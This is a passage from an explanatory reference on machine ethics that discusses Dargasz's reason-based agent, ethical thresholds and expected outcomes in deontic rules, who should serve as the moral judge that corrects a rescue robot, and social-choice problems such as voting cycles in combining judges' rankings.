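Dargasz argues that total rewards are the wrong measure for a reason-based agent, because using them assumes that the best agent is the one with the best results. She instead examined the rules the agent had learned and its behavior in selected situations. The agent passed because it reasoned the same way as the program that had taught it. The result shows that the logic, the corrections and the networks can work together in a small world, which nobody had demonstrated for this design, but it does not show that the program taught the right priorities or that the agent could learn from real people.

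The tests also involved only two duties. Dargasz reports results for one trained agent of each kind per world, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary if she repeated the training. She describes the experiments as initial and calls for larger test suites with more duties and less predictable people.

Counting results does not presuppose consequentialism if the counts stay separate. A deontologist who thinks pushing people is wrong also wants to know how often the robot does it, but would reject adding pushes and rescues together, as if enough rescues could make up for a push. Dargasz uses results in this limited way, as a warning that the judge may need to reconsider. For example, if the robot reaches fewer than half of the people it rushes to save, the judge might no longer think that the rush justifies a push.

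She also suggests the Ethical Turing Test, in which people assess whether a machine's decisions are ethically adequate. Anderson and Anderson did something similar when they compared GenEth's answers with those of ethicists. Critics object that observers see what the machine decides but not why. Dargasz proposes showing them the machine's reasoning as well.

Observers would need to see both the robot's reasoning and its actions. If they saw only the reasoning on the right bridge, they would approve of a robot that was about to push someone in. If they saw only the push, they might conclude that the robot had never learned the no-push rule and try to teach it again. A tester could also present situations in pairs. The robot should behave equally well whether someone stands on the left bridge or the right, but it should behave differently depending on whether the person in its way is about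 to step aside or cannot move.

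## May expected outcomes count as morally relevant?

To distinguish someone who is about to step aside from someone who cannot move, a robot must be able to predict what will happen while it waits. The reason-based agent's rules take no account of such predictions, which keeps its priorities stable but limits it. Dargasz suggests three ways to remove this limitation.

Whether a designer should want to remove it depends on whether expected outcomes may count as morally relevant. An expected outcome is the total value of an act's possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a saved life counts as 1 and a rescue attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the attempt has an expected outcome of 0.6.

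### Thresholds that nobody chose

One argument against using expected outcomes starts from the tipping points of reward-trained agents:

1. An agent that decides by expected outcomes will change its behaviour abruptly at some probability.
2. In an agent trained on rewards, that probability is a by-product of the rewards and of how the environment works.
3. A number that determines whom the agent puts at risk should not be a by-product.
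4. So an agent should not use expected outcomes to settle moral conflicts.

An ethical threshold is a numerical cut-off whose value makes a moral difference to what the agent does. Dargasz thinks it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to design rewards that make an agent change its priorities at exactly the intended point. She expects that inferring the rewards from human behaviour or feedback would help, but the threshold would still exist.

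The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that people should choose ethical thresholds deliberately. A designer can meet that requirement by writing the threshold down where others can object to it. Dargasz reaches a similar conclusion, since all three of her remedies allow thresholds.

The agent's bridge-guarding network already estimates the risk that a move will push someone, and the shield blocks moves whose estimate exceeds 0.8. In the world where collisions always push people, only moves onto an occupied bridge square exceed that threshold. If an engineer retrained the network in a world where collisions push people half the time, and rewarded it with 1 for each push it found, its estimates for collisions should settle near 0.5. The shield would then let the agent walk into people, even though the no-push rule and its place in the ranking had not changed.

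Perception also requires thresholds. The simulation labels its facts as certain, but a camera system might put the probability that a swimmer is in trouble at only 70 per cent. Somebody has to decide how high that probability must be to trigger the rescue rule. The robot's moral behaviour therefore depends on probabilities even if its rules leave out expected outcomes.

### What a strict ranking can demand

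One argument for counting expected outcomes as morally relevant is that the reason-based agent is supposed to be open to people with different ethical theories. Many of them think that the chance of saving someone matters, and an agent that cannot represent this chance cannot learn from them. Dargasz accepts that signs such as a drowning person's movements are morally relevant. Frantic movements may mean that there is little time left, while a calm person can probably stay afloat for longer.

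Another argument is that strict priorities can lead to catastrophe. Dargasz uses a familiar case in which a terrorist has hidden a bomb that will soon kill thousands of people, and the only way to find it is to torture the captured suspect. A deontologist who forbids torture whatever the consequences has to let the bomb go off. Critics call this fanaticism. One reply is that the case is unrealistic, because interrogators never know that torture will work. But someone who thinks probabilities are irrelevant can't use that reply, because it relies on one.

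At the bridge, either ranking can produce a result of this kind. If the no-push rule comes first, the robot is not allowed to push one person aside to save a hundred. If the rescue rule comes first, the robot has to attempt a rescue however small the chance of success. Suppose the drowning person is four steps away and has a 0.9 probability of drowning at each step. The probability that they survive that long is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and the robot still has to knock someone off the bridge to try.

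Dargasz's description of reasoning about expected outcomes as consequentialist is too narrow, because most deontologists also think that consequences matter, alongside other things. A duty to rescue people is a duty to bring about a result, so anyone who takes it seriously has to care which method is likely to work. Even people who believe in absolute duties can take consequences into account. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* uses a model in which absolute duties come first, but benevolence can still help to rank options when no absolute duty decides between them.

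A probability can also be a reason in its own right. "She will probably drown if the robot waits" is a fact about the situation, and it counts in favour of going now. It seems as good a reason as "she is drowning", which matters largely because of what is likely to happen next. The therapy chatbot that Jahn and colleagues describe learns a rule of this kind, to report foreseeable harm. The rule depends on a likely outcome, but it takes priority over privacy without the chatbot adding up benefits, so it does not make the chatbot a consequentialist.

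The word "foreseeable" implies an unstated ethical threshold, however, because somebody has to decide how likely the harm must be. GRACE also lets expected outcomes influence moral choices less visibly, because it leaves unranked conflicts, such as that between reporting the danger and following the patient's wish, to the Decision-Making Module. If that module is a language model, its threshold for intervening is as hidden as a reward-trained agent's.

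### Duties with an upper limit

Threshold deontology is an attempt to keep strict duties but avoid catastrophes. On this view, a duty applies regardless of the consequences until the harm from following it passes some limit. The robot may not push one person into the river to save two people or ten, but it may do so to save a thousand. Some versions set the same limit for every duty. Others set a higher limit for graver wrongs, so breaking a promise takes less to justify than killing.

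The default logic can already make a rule give way when enough lives are at stake, provided the robot can count. A designer could rank the no-push rule above the ordinary rescue rule, then add a third rule, ranked above both, that requires a rescue if at least 100 people are drowning. The robot would refuse to push someone to save 99 people but would do it to save 100.

That example also shows why critics find the threshold arbitrary. The hundredth person's life is worth no more than anyone else's, yet having that person in the water changes what the robot may do to the person on the bridge. Nothing seems to make 100 the right number instead of 99 or 150. Defenders can answer that the limit is real but vague, like the boundary between a small crowd and a large one. This may satisfy a philosopher, but an engineer who builds threshold deontology into a robot has to choose a number, which requires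 more precision than the theory provides.

### Absolute duties under risk

An absolutist, who sets no limit beyond which a duty gives way, still has to deal with probabilities, because people are rarely certain whether an act will break a duty. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates the problem with a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he means to kill them. If he does, an absolutist can regard shooting him as defence against an attacker. If he has no idea what he is about to do, shooting him would be intentionally killing an innocent person, which the absolutist forbids.

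Tarsney lists three answers that an absolutist should not give. They are easy to apply to a robot that may never push anyone and has to cross a bridge in fog:

- The robot may cross only if it is certain that nobody is there. It would then never cross, since it is never certain.
- The robot may cross unless it is certain that somebody is there. The duty would then almost never restrict it.
- The robot may cross if nobody is in fact there. It cannot follow this instruction, because it does not know the fact.

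The natural alternative is to forbid an act if the probability that it breaks the duty is above some threshold between 0 and 1, but this threshold looks as arbitrary as the 100 swimmers. In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It would be odd if going to the game were entirely innocent when the probability that they promised is 0.27, but strictly forbidden when it is 0.28.

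Smith and Jackson also object that small risks add up. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 per cent risk of pushing someone each time it crosses the bridge, and the threshold is 2 per cent. Each crossing is permitted, but the risk of pushing at least one person is nearly 3 per cent over three crossings and about 63 per cent over a hundred. If the robot may make each crossing, it seems it may make all of them, yet a plan to make a hundred crossings has a risk far above the threshold.

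Smith and Jackson conclude that uncertainty is a fatal problem, at least for absolutists. In reply, Patrick Hawley defended a version of the threshold view in 2008, and Yoaav Isaacs suggested in 2014 that a risky act is permissible only if the agent knows that it will not break the duty. Tarsney instead tries to show where the threshold comes from.

His method is stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. Suppose you can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and a ticket that pays $2 if it lands tails. The two tickets are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2, so it dominates, and it is hard to think of any reason to choose the heads ticket.

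For an absolutist, keeping the promise to Petunia is better than any enjoyment, and breaking it is worse than any boredom. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are therefore keeping a promise, seeing the game when there was no promise, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a promise. Let p be the probability that there was a promise. The probability of an outcome at least as good as seeing the game when there was no promise is p for painting and 1 − p for going to the game. For each of the other outcomes, painting is at least as likely as the game to lead to something at least as good. Painting therefore dominates if p is at least 0.5.

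The 0.5 limit follows from the order of the outcomes, so nobody had to choose it. Tarsney also derives a reply to the objection about accumulating risks, though he calls the reply intuitively imperfect. The larger difficulty for a robot is that stochastic dominance gives little guidance below 0.5. If a robot has a 40 per cent chance of pushing someone while delivering a parcel, dominance alone does not rule out the delivery. Most designers would want a much lower limit and would need another argument for it. The simple case also includes an option that is certainly permissible. There is no such option at the blocked bridge, because waiting risks failing to save one person and crossing risks pushing another.

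### Doing a duty well enough

Dargasz's first remedy is to relax what counts as fulfilling a duty, so that the rescue network's preferred move is no longer the only one allowed. Under the relaxed test, a move fulfils the duty to rescue if

expected return for the rescue after the move > τ

where the expected return is the discounted reward the robot can expect and τ is an ethical threshold. This is a form of satisficing, a term from the study of human decisions for choosing an option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one.

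The relaxed test would have prevented pushes in the experiment where waiting one step lowered the value of a rescue from 0.59 to 0.53. With τ at 0.5, standing still would have counted as part of the rescue. Both duties would then have permitted standing still, and the robot would have obeyed both without using its ranking. The test would also let the robot do its job when little is at stake. On one of Dargasz's maps, a person is stuck in the water but cannot drown, and the robot can deliver its package on the way to the rescue by taking a slightly longer route. Her agent always takes the direct route, although she thinks the detour would probably be permissible.

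But the test does not depend on why the robot delays. Suppose a drowning person is four steps away, the bridge is empty, and the risk of drowning is 0.10 per step. The person has a 66 per cent chance of survival if the robot goes straight there, and 53 per cent if it first spends two steps on its delivery. If τ is 0.5 and the return equals the chance of survival, the delay still counts as fulfilling the duty, so the robot may increase the person's risk of death to deliver a parcel. To prevent this, a designer would have to allow a second-best rescue only where the best one breaks another duty.

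Because training discounts later rewards, the return does not equal the chance of survival. At a discount factor of 0.9, a rescue that is certain to succeed in seven steps has a return of only about 0.48, so a robot with τ set to 0.5 would classify it as inadequate. The meaning of τ therefore depends on the discount factor, which engineers usually choose to make training work.

Dargasz raises a different problem, that the robot's explanations could mislead people. Its display would show it fulfilling the duty to rescue while it stood still at the end of the bridge. She thinks the explanation would have to include the threshold. She also insists that designers must be free not to set one, because defining duties in terms of "good enough" may impose a consequentialist way of thinking. Many consequentialists would also object to defining duties this way, since they want the best available result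 rather than an adequate one.

### Rescue before drowning

Another remedy is to reword the duty as a duty to rescue people before they drown, which often leaves the robot time to wait at the bridge. Dargasz observes that someone who thinks a rescue is good enough as long as the robot arrives in time may really have this duty in mind.

Because the new wording leaves out both speed and people who are stuck but in no danger, she suggests keeping the original duty as well and ranking the duties as follows:

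1. Rescue people before they drown.
2. Do not push anyone off the bridge.
3. Rescue people as quickly as possible.

If there is time to wait, the robot can obey the first two duties together, and the second defeats the third, so the robot waits for the bridge to clear and then hurries. If there is no time, the first duty defeats the second and the robot crosses at once. If nobody is in the way, the robot goes straight to the person in the water. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it may still want the second duty ranked highest, but the robot no longer pushes people needlessly.

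This works well if the robot knows how long people can stay afloat. If drowning is random, the robot has to decide what counts as rescuing someone before they drown, and it faces the same choices as the robot in the fog. If only a certain rescue counts, no move fulfils the first duty. If any chance of success counts, waiting always fulfils it, even when the chance is 1 in 10,000. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time, but the new wording then moves that threshold into the meaning of "before they drown", where a reviewer who reads only the rules will not find it.

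### Letting expected outcomes set the ranking

Dargasz's remaining proposal keeps the duties as they are and lets the expected outcome decide which takes priority. Horty had already developed a logic for this in a 2007 paper, *Reasons as Defaults*, which has the same title as his later book. In a variable-priority default theory, some of the default rules have conclusions about the priority of other rules, so the priority order isn't fixed in advance.

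To make this possible, the logic gives each rule a name, so that one rule can refer to another. The background information includes the general principles that no rule ranks above itself and that if one rule ranks above a second, and the second above a third, the first ranks above the third. One rule ranks above another in a scenario if the background information and the scenario's conclusions together imply that it does. The tests for defeated and binding rules stay the same, except that they use the ranking implied by the scenario.

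Dargasz adds two rules to the rescue rule and the no-push rule. In words, they are:

- If some move that avoids pushing anyone would keep the expected return for the rescue above the threshold, rank the no-push rule above the rescue rule.
- If no such move exists, rank the rescue rule above the no-push rule.

(Her formulas appear to state the two rankings the other way round, but her explanation of them makes the intention clear.)

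Suppose one person is blocking the bridge, another is drowning, and waiting keeps the expected return above the threshold. These conditions trigger the priority rule that ranks the no-push rule above the rescue rule. In a scenario that contains this priority rule and the no-push rule, the ranking defeats the rescue rule. This scenario is proper, and the robot waits. A scenario that contains the same priority rule and the rescue rule is not proper, because the ranking defeats one of the scenario's own rules.

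This remedy has an advantage over the others because it puts the threshold in a rule's premise. The robot's display can show that it is waiting because the chance of a successful rescue is still high enough, and anyone who thinks the figure is wrong can say so. Dargasz wants the moral judge to teach the threshold case by case, but doesn't specify how. One way could be to narrow it down using the judge's responses. If the judge accepts waiting when the return is 0.6 but objects when it is 0.4, the threshold must lie between them. But a judge watching the robot at a real river would seldom know these figures, and the robot's estimates of them could be wrong.

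### A test with three drowning risks

The following example is this reference's own, not one of Dargasz's experiments. A robot can reach a drowning person in four steps if it crosses a bridge at once and risks pushing someone off, or in six steps if it lets the person on the bridge leave first. For simplicity, the robot ignores discounting and waits if the drowning person's probability of surviving all six steps is above 0.5. If the risk of drowning at each step is d, the probability of surviving n steps is (1 − d)ⁿ.

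| Risk of drowning per step | Survival if the robot waits | Survival if it goes at once | Gain from going at once | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.656 | 0.125 | waits |
| 0.11 | 0.497 | 0.627 | 0.130 | goes |
| 0.30 | 0.118 | 0.240 | 0.122 | goes |

The robot changes its priorities when the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.11, although Dargasz says this same change should not reverse an agent's priorities. Her rule makes the threshold visible but leaves the robot's behaviour just as abrupt.

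The more serious problem is that the rule depends on the drowning person's chance of survival if the robot waits, when it should depend on how much going at once improves that chance. The improvement is 12 or 13 percentage points in every row, yet the robot puts the person on the bridge at risk in two cases and not in the third. The rule becomes harder to defend as rescue becomes hopeless. At a drowning risk of 0.90, the chance of survival is about 1 in a million if the robot waits and 1 in 10,000 if it goes. Since the first figure is below 0.5, the robot goes and may push someone off the bridge with almost no benefit to the drowning person.

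The robot can also wait too long. Suppose the risk is 0.10 and the robot expects the person on the bridge to leave within two steps, but they stay. If the drowning person is still alive, the calculation is the same as before and the robot waits again. If the bridge clears after eight steps, the rescue takes twelve in total, and the drowning person had only a 0.28 chance at the outset of surviving that long, even though each decision to wait met the threshold. This resembles the objection about accumulating risks, except that the robot repeatedly risks failing to help someone instead of harming them.

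### Comparing the two options

A better rule would compare going with waiting. The robot would cross at once only if the gain for the drowning person is large enough compared with the danger to the person on the bridge. Let h be the probability that crossing kills the person on the bridge, and let m be how many times worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. The robot goes if

gain in survival from going at once > m × h

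Suppose half of all collisions push the person into the water and one in ten of those pushed dies, so that h is 0.05. If m is 1, the robot treats both lives alike and chooses to go in all three rows of the table. With the same m but a drowning risk of 0.90, it waits, because there is almost nothing to gain. If m is 3, the gain has to exceed 0.15. With a four-step and a six-step rescue, the gain is never more than about 0.148, so the robot waits whatever the risk of drowning.

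The comparison removes the strange difference between the rows for these values of m, as well as the pointless pushes. Some abrupt changes remain. If m is 2.5, the gain has to exceed 0.125, and the robot again waits at a risk of 0.10 and goes at 0.11. This is unavoidable because the robot has to choose between two moves. Any rule that doesn't choose at random will have a tipping point unless it gives the same answer at every risk.

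But some tipping points are worse than others. Under the comparison, the robot switches options where the considerations on both sides are equally strong by the designer's own standard, so it matters little that a small change decides which option it picks. Under the rule with the 0.5 threshold, the robot switches at a point where the balance between the two options has hardly changed. Dargasz's requirement of moral robustness is more reasonable if it rules out only this second kind of tipping point, since an agent that considers probabilities at all cannot avoid the first.

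Some deontologists will say that a designer who accepts the comparison has already conceded the argument to consequentialism, because the robot now weighs one person's chances against another's. The philosopher Seth Lazar has defended a similar approach, in which breaking a duty has a finite negative value that an agent can multiply by a probability. Tarsney thinks this approach gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. He also finds it less appealing than either utilitarianism or an absolutist theory, because it sacrifices simplicity to fit doubtful intuitions.

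This objection to the robot's rule seems too strong. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally has to set m at 1. Anyone who sets it at 3 thinks that it matters who causes a death as well as how many people die, which is a characteristic deontological belief. The rule also covers only one conflict, and the robot can have other rules about promises or privacy that involve no weighing. The designer concedes only that expected outcomes are among the things that matter, which most deontologists already accept.

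Absolutists do not accept the comparison for duties they regard as absolute, and no finite value of m expresses their view. A designer who wants absolutists to be able to use the framework has to make the comparison optional, as Dargasz intends for all her ways of including expected outcomes. The robot can then keep a fixed ranking with the no-push rule at the top, but its designer has to accept that it will let a hundred people drown if saving them would break that rule.

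For everyone else, the comparison makes the reason-based agent look much more like its rival. If training succeeded, a robot trained with a reward of 1 for each life saved and a penalty of m for each death it causes, without discounting future rewards, would make the same choices at this bridge. The reason-based agent has m in a rule that applies to a single conflict, so people can change it without retraining the robot's networks.

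## Who may be the moral judge

In the reason-based design, the moral judge decides questions such as whether causing a death counts as three times worse than failing to prevent one, and whether the robot should make that comparison at all. The design leaves most moral questions open, so whoever holds this role determines much of what the robot will treat as right.

### What the judge decides

The judge's corrections determine which facts the robot treats as reasons and how those reasons rank. Dargasz regards the ethical thresholds as moral choices that programmers should not make, so she would have the judge set those too. She would also let the judge decide whether expected outcomes count at all.

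She also suggests that the same kind of feedback could teach the robot non-moral reasons, such as the value of finishing its delivery or being polite. The judge would then decide when the robot's job may come before a moral duty. If someone is stuck in the water but in no danger, the judge could allow the robot to drop off its package on the way to help. A delivery firm that acted as judge would have a financial interest in that decision.

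The published versions of the design differ in how much authority they give the judge. Baum and colleagues define the judge, which may be a person or a program, only by the corrections it returns, without mentioning any right to hold the role. Dargasz wants a human or a group with legitimate authority to replace her automatic judges. Jahn and colleagues call the Moral Advisor in GRACE the "ultimate authority" on moral guidance. The agent may in principle challenge its rules, but the advisor has the final say. In a more advanced version, the advisor might also decide what a rule means when the system's modules produce conflicting interpretations.

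Even a judge with ultimate authority depends on the designers, who choose which facts the robot can register. As Jahn and colleagues note, the judge also usually sees only part of the situation, which may not be the part the robot sees. Suppose the robot's camera showed an empty bridge and the judge's camera showed someone standing on it. The judge would correct the robot's reasons, although the mistake was in what the robot saw.

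### Candidates for the role

Someone can qualify as a moral judge through competence, meaning that their moral verdicts tend to be right, or through legitimacy, meaning that they have the right to decide for the people affected. An excellent ethicist who hacked into a robot would be competent but would have no right to decide for those people. An elected council might have that right without being very good at moral judgment.

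Dargasz proposes involving ethicists in the feedback. Ethicists are practiced at noticing considerations others overlook and at saying exactly which fact supports a verdict, which the robot's corrections require. The ethicists who tested GenEth also agreed with most of its answers. But the search for an alternative to ethical theories began because ethicists disagree about them. A company could appoint three utilitarians and truthfully say that experts had taught its robot. Expertise in ethics also doesn't give anyone the right to decide which risks a town's residents must accept.

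Stakeholders, whom Dargasz mentions as possible judges, have a stronger claim in that respect because they live with the consequences and may know things that an outsider does not, such as that local children jump off the bridge for fun in summer. But it is hard to decide who counts as a stakeholder. The manufacturer, the delivery firm and its customers all have a stake in the robot, and so do the pedestrians who will be on the bridge tomorrow. The firms can send someone to every meeting, but the pedestrians may go unrepresented because they do not yet know that they are stakeholders.

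GRACE also allows a single user to be the advisor. This could work for a robot that only tidies its owner's house. It would be a poor choice for the therapy chatbot, because a patient who wanted to hurt himself could teach it that his wishes come before reporting the danger.

An expert committee might include ethicists, lawyers, engineers and residents, much as hospital ethics committees draw on several professions. Its members could hear each other's arguments and publish their reasons, and a city could replace them if they did badly. However, the robot acts every second, and a committee that might meet only once a month would have to focus on complaints and serious incidents, leaving many mistakes uncorrected. Whoever appointed the members would also have considerable influence over their verdicts.

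The public as a whole has the best claim to legitimacy in a democracy, and the Moral Machine project has already collected people's answers to trolley problems involving autonomous vehicles. Noothigattu and colleagues then proposed estimating how much weight each person gives to different considerations and averaging these weights across the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines, for a population made up of a majority and a minority, whether this averaging is fair and whether people can gain by answering strategically.

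A simple version of the bridge shows how both problems can arise. Suppose 60 per cent of people care only about the person in the water and 40 per cent only about the person on the bridge. After averaging, the robot gives the risk to the person in the water a weight of 0.6 and the risk to the person on the bridge a weight of 0.4. It crosses unless the danger to the person on the bridge is more than 1.5 times the benefit to the person in the water. If the danger and the benefit are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the robot does what the minority wants in only a third of cases, although the minority makes up 40 per cent of the population.

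The majority can do even better by lying. If its members claim that danger to the person on the bridge has a weight of −2/3, as though such danger were good, the average weight becomes 0.6 × (−2/3) + 0.4 × 1 = 0. The robot then ignores the person on the bridge completely.

The minority fares worse with a reason-based agent, because the agent ranks rules instead of averaging weights. If the public votes on which rule comes first, the rescue rule wins by 60 per cent to 40, and the minority never gets its way when the two duties conflict.

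Outsiders may also try to change what the public thinks. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (not the Kevin Baum who works on the reason-based agent) warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them. For example, a delivery firm that wanted its robots to stop less often could pay for a campaign about late deliveries of medicine just before the vote, without needing access to the robots' software.

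A collectively written constitution, another option in GRACE, would offer some protection against sudden swings in opinion. People could debate it before any robot went into service, and it could include rights that a majority cannot vote away. But someone would still have to watch the robot and report what it did wrong. If the constitution includes both "protect life" and "do not harm anyone", someone must also act as judge and decide which clause comes first at the blocked bridge.

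The judge could be a language model. In constitutional AI, a training method, a model does much of the work of human raters by giving feedback based on written principles. Such a judge could assess every step the robot takes, which no committee could do. Jahn and colleagues object that constitutional AI relies on opaque neural reasoning and offers no transparent justification. They also cite Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, which predicted moral judgements well but showed systematic biases. The robot most needs a judge when it faces trade-offs between moral considerations, but the models in *MoReBench* were weak at explaining these trade-offs.

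A language model also has no legitimacy of its own, so its verdicts have authority only if people with the right to decide have approved both the principles and the model that applies them. It fits more naturally as an assistant that flags incidents and drafts corrections for a human judge.

### The regress objection

Whoever takes on the role, critics can object that the design has only postponed the choice of an ethical theory:

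1. The robot gets its reasons and their ranking from the judge.
2. In hard cases, the judge has to rely on an ethical theory or on popular opinion.
3. If the judge relies on a theory, the robot inherits it.
4. If the judge relies on popular opinion, the design treats popular approval as what makes a reason good, which is a form of relativism.
5. So the design depends on a disputed view about ethics after all.

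Relativism here is the view that what is right depends on what some society or group believes. The objection leads to a regress because the question of which theory is right has become the question of whose judgement is right. If someone proposes who should choose the judge, critics can ask what entitles that person to choose.

Dargasz says that fixing the judge's rules at the design stage is in tension with her aim of doing without an ethical ground truth. But she also worries that relying on public opinion, with its vague intuitions and changing moods, could commit a system to relativism without anyone noticing. Baum and colleagues say in a footnote that they plan to explore automating the feedback using a higher-level moral principle or theory. If that theory were utilitarianism, the robot would learn rules and rankings that approximate utilitarian verdicts.

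One reply is that the second premise leaves out how most people judge cases. Someone who corrects a robot for ignoring a drowning man doesn't need to consult a theory or an opinion poll. This reply is convincing for easy cases but weaker for hard ones, such as choosing between a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old, though even there the judge does not need a complete theory.

A robot learns its judge's priorities but not the theory behind them. A utilitarian might teach a robot to put rescue first because that saves more lives overall, and a deontologist might teach another the same order because she thinks the duty to save lives is especially strict. The two robots would have identical rules, and another judge could later teach either of them different priorities. The design is therefore independent of ethical theories, but a trained robot is only partly so, because it follows the particular priorities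 it was taught.

Giving the public the final say over a robot does not by itself imply relativism, because having the final say is different from being right. A jury's verdict settles whether a defendant goes to prison, but it does not make him guilty, and people who accept the jury's authority can still think it made a mistake. Relativism follows only if designers define good moral reasoning as whatever the judge approves of. Dargasz and her colleagues can avoid this by keeping to their idea of external justification, which requires support from the reasons that actually exist. The judge's approval is then only evidence that the robot's actions are justified, and the strength of that evidence depends on the judge's competence.

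Dargasz suggests a starting set of widely supported reasons, perhaps in a rough order, which would leave the judge less to decide. But ethical theories agree less about how to rank reasons than about the reasons themselves, so the judge would still have to settle the blocked bridge case. Someone also has to decide which theories are serious enough to consult.

A starting set would do little to restrain a bad judge under the current learning procedure. The judge cannot delete the rescue rule, but could add a rule such as "if a parcel is urgent, deliver it" and rank it above the rescue rule. To prevent this, the designers would have to protect some rankings from correction, much as some constitutions protect basic rights from ordinary legislation. These rankings would need especially wide support because the judge could not change them.

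The regress about who appoints the judge can end in practice even if philosophy can't resolve it. A city council sets the speed limit outside a school, which affects who lives and dies, and residents accept its right to do so without asking it to prove an ethical theory. The council could appoint a judge for delivery robots on the same basis. Residents who disagreed with the judge's priorities could campaign to change them, as they can with a speed limit.

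### Three judges and a circle

A council would probably appoint several people instead of one, and their views would have to be combined. Social choice theory studies ways to do this, such as voting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of AI systems should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. The paper also asks whether feedback from diverse people will be inconsistent and make a system behave inconsistently.

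It can do so even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose the robot has three duties: to rescue people (R), not to push anyone (N) and to keep a promise (K), here a promise to bring a patient her insulin by noon. Three judges rank them as follows:

- The first judge puts saving lives first and promises last, so her order is R, N, K.
- The second thinks that harming people and breaking promises are both worse than failing to help, so his order is N, K, R.
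- The third thinks the patient is relying on the robot and that most people who fall in will survive, so her order is K, R, N.

They decide to vote on each pair of duties.

| Question | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R or N? | R | N | R | R, by 2 to 1 |
| N or K? | N | N | K | N, by 2 to 1 |
| K or R? | R | K | K | K, by 2 to 1 |

The results form a circle. Rescue ranks above not pushing, not pushing above the promise, and the promise above rescue. Baum and colleagues require a priority order without circles, so no valid order can contain all three results.

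If the robot stored the three results anyway, it could still resolve a conflict between any two duties by following the vote on that pair, but it would fail when all three conflicted. For example, it might stand between two bridges with someone on each. The western bridge leads to a drowning person and the eastern one to the patient. The promise then defeats the rescue rule, the rescue rule defeats the no-push rule, and the no-push rule defeats the promise. No duty is left, so the shield allows every action.

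Dargasz's version does worse, because it adds the rankings that follow from those it already has. Since R is above N and N is above K, it ranks R above K, although the judges have voted for K above R. So every duty ends up both above and below every other. If both bridges were empty and the robot had to choose only between the rescue and the insulin, each rule would defeat the other, and the robot would have no duty to do either.

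The judges could avoid the circle by voting in rounds, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining duty. If they start with R against N, R wins and then loses to K. If they start with N against K, N wins and then loses to R. If they start with K against R, K wins and then loses to N. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore make any of the three duties win.

Any voting rule that treats the judges alike and the duties alike has to declare a tie, because each duty is first on one list, second on another and third on the remaining one. Breaking the tie means favouring one judge or one duty. This example is unusual, however, since a circle would appear in only 12 of 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, if each judge picked one of the six possible orders at random. Some statistical assumptions about people's rankings also make the problem easier. *Classes of Aggregation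 Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) describes a setting that avoids many of the impossibility results in social choice theory and suits many well-known voting rules. A designer can cite the properties of these rules to justify a decision.

The judges could also adopt a ranking only when more than two thirds of them support it. This rules out circles of three. If each of the three rankings had that much support, fewer than a third of the judges would oppose each one, so at least one judge would support all three, and that judge's own order would be a circle. Here no ranking has enough support, so the duties would stay unranked, and the 2024 robot would choose between them at random. The required majority also grows as rules are added, and with ten rules it would have to exceed nine tenths to rule out every possible circle.

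Another problem arises because the robot needs a reason as well as a verdict. Suppose it crosses a bridge, pushes someone off, saves a drowning person and arrives late with the insulin. One judge says it acted wrongly because it pushed someone, another because it broke its promise, and the third thinks it did well. The panel finds by two votes to one that the robot acted wrongly, but neither reason has a majority. The learning procedure requires a duty together with the fact that supports it, and the panel has no such pair that a majority accepts. It could send both corrections, but two of the three judges reject each one.

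Training an agent on rewards would hide these disagreements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people assess a model's outputs, and developers train a scoring function on their assessments. If the three judges compared the duties in pairs, the usual method would give all three duties the same score, because each wins one comparison by 2 to 1 and loses another by 2 to 1. The scores would also be equal if the judges had no preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes how developers can use the principles of social choice theory to identify such failures in the ways they combine feedback and to find more explicit ways of handling disagreement.

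### Choices that come before the vote

Choosing a voting method is only one of the decisions that a designer has to make. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a society has no single aggregate ethical view that a machine could discover. Designers have to make three sets of decisions before the machine can follow anyone's views:

- Standing concerns whose views count. A town could ask only its adult residents or also children, visitors and people in the next town downstream.
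- Measurement concerns how to find out what those people think. Someone who says in a questionnaire that rescue comes first may change her mind after watching a video of the robot knocking a man off a bridge.
- Aggregation concerns how to combine the views, for example by voting on pairs or averaging weights.

He argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, since an AI that consulted society about them would already need to know whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Some of the options could have catastrophic results. But he adds that designers who don't use social choice face similar questions, such as whether future generations count, and he thinks these questions can matter more than whether to use social choice.

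In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik extend the argument by distinguishing between combining several people's views and combining the moral considerations that bear on an action. Their example is a system deciding whether to censor "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in a war. They mark how three considerations bear on each option.

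| Consideration | Censor the photograph | Leave it online |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | favourable | unfavourable |
| It is in the public domain | neutral | favourable |
| It is historically important | unfavourable | favourable |

If an option needs at least two favourable marks to be permissible, only leaving the photograph online is permissible. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The results differ only because the same marks are combined in different ways.

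Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking people to vote does not remove this step. Each of the three judges at the bridge had already weighed lives, harms and promises to arrive at a ranking, and the vote only combined these rankings. In their view, combining opinions means the moral weighing happens elsewhere, often where it is harder to see.

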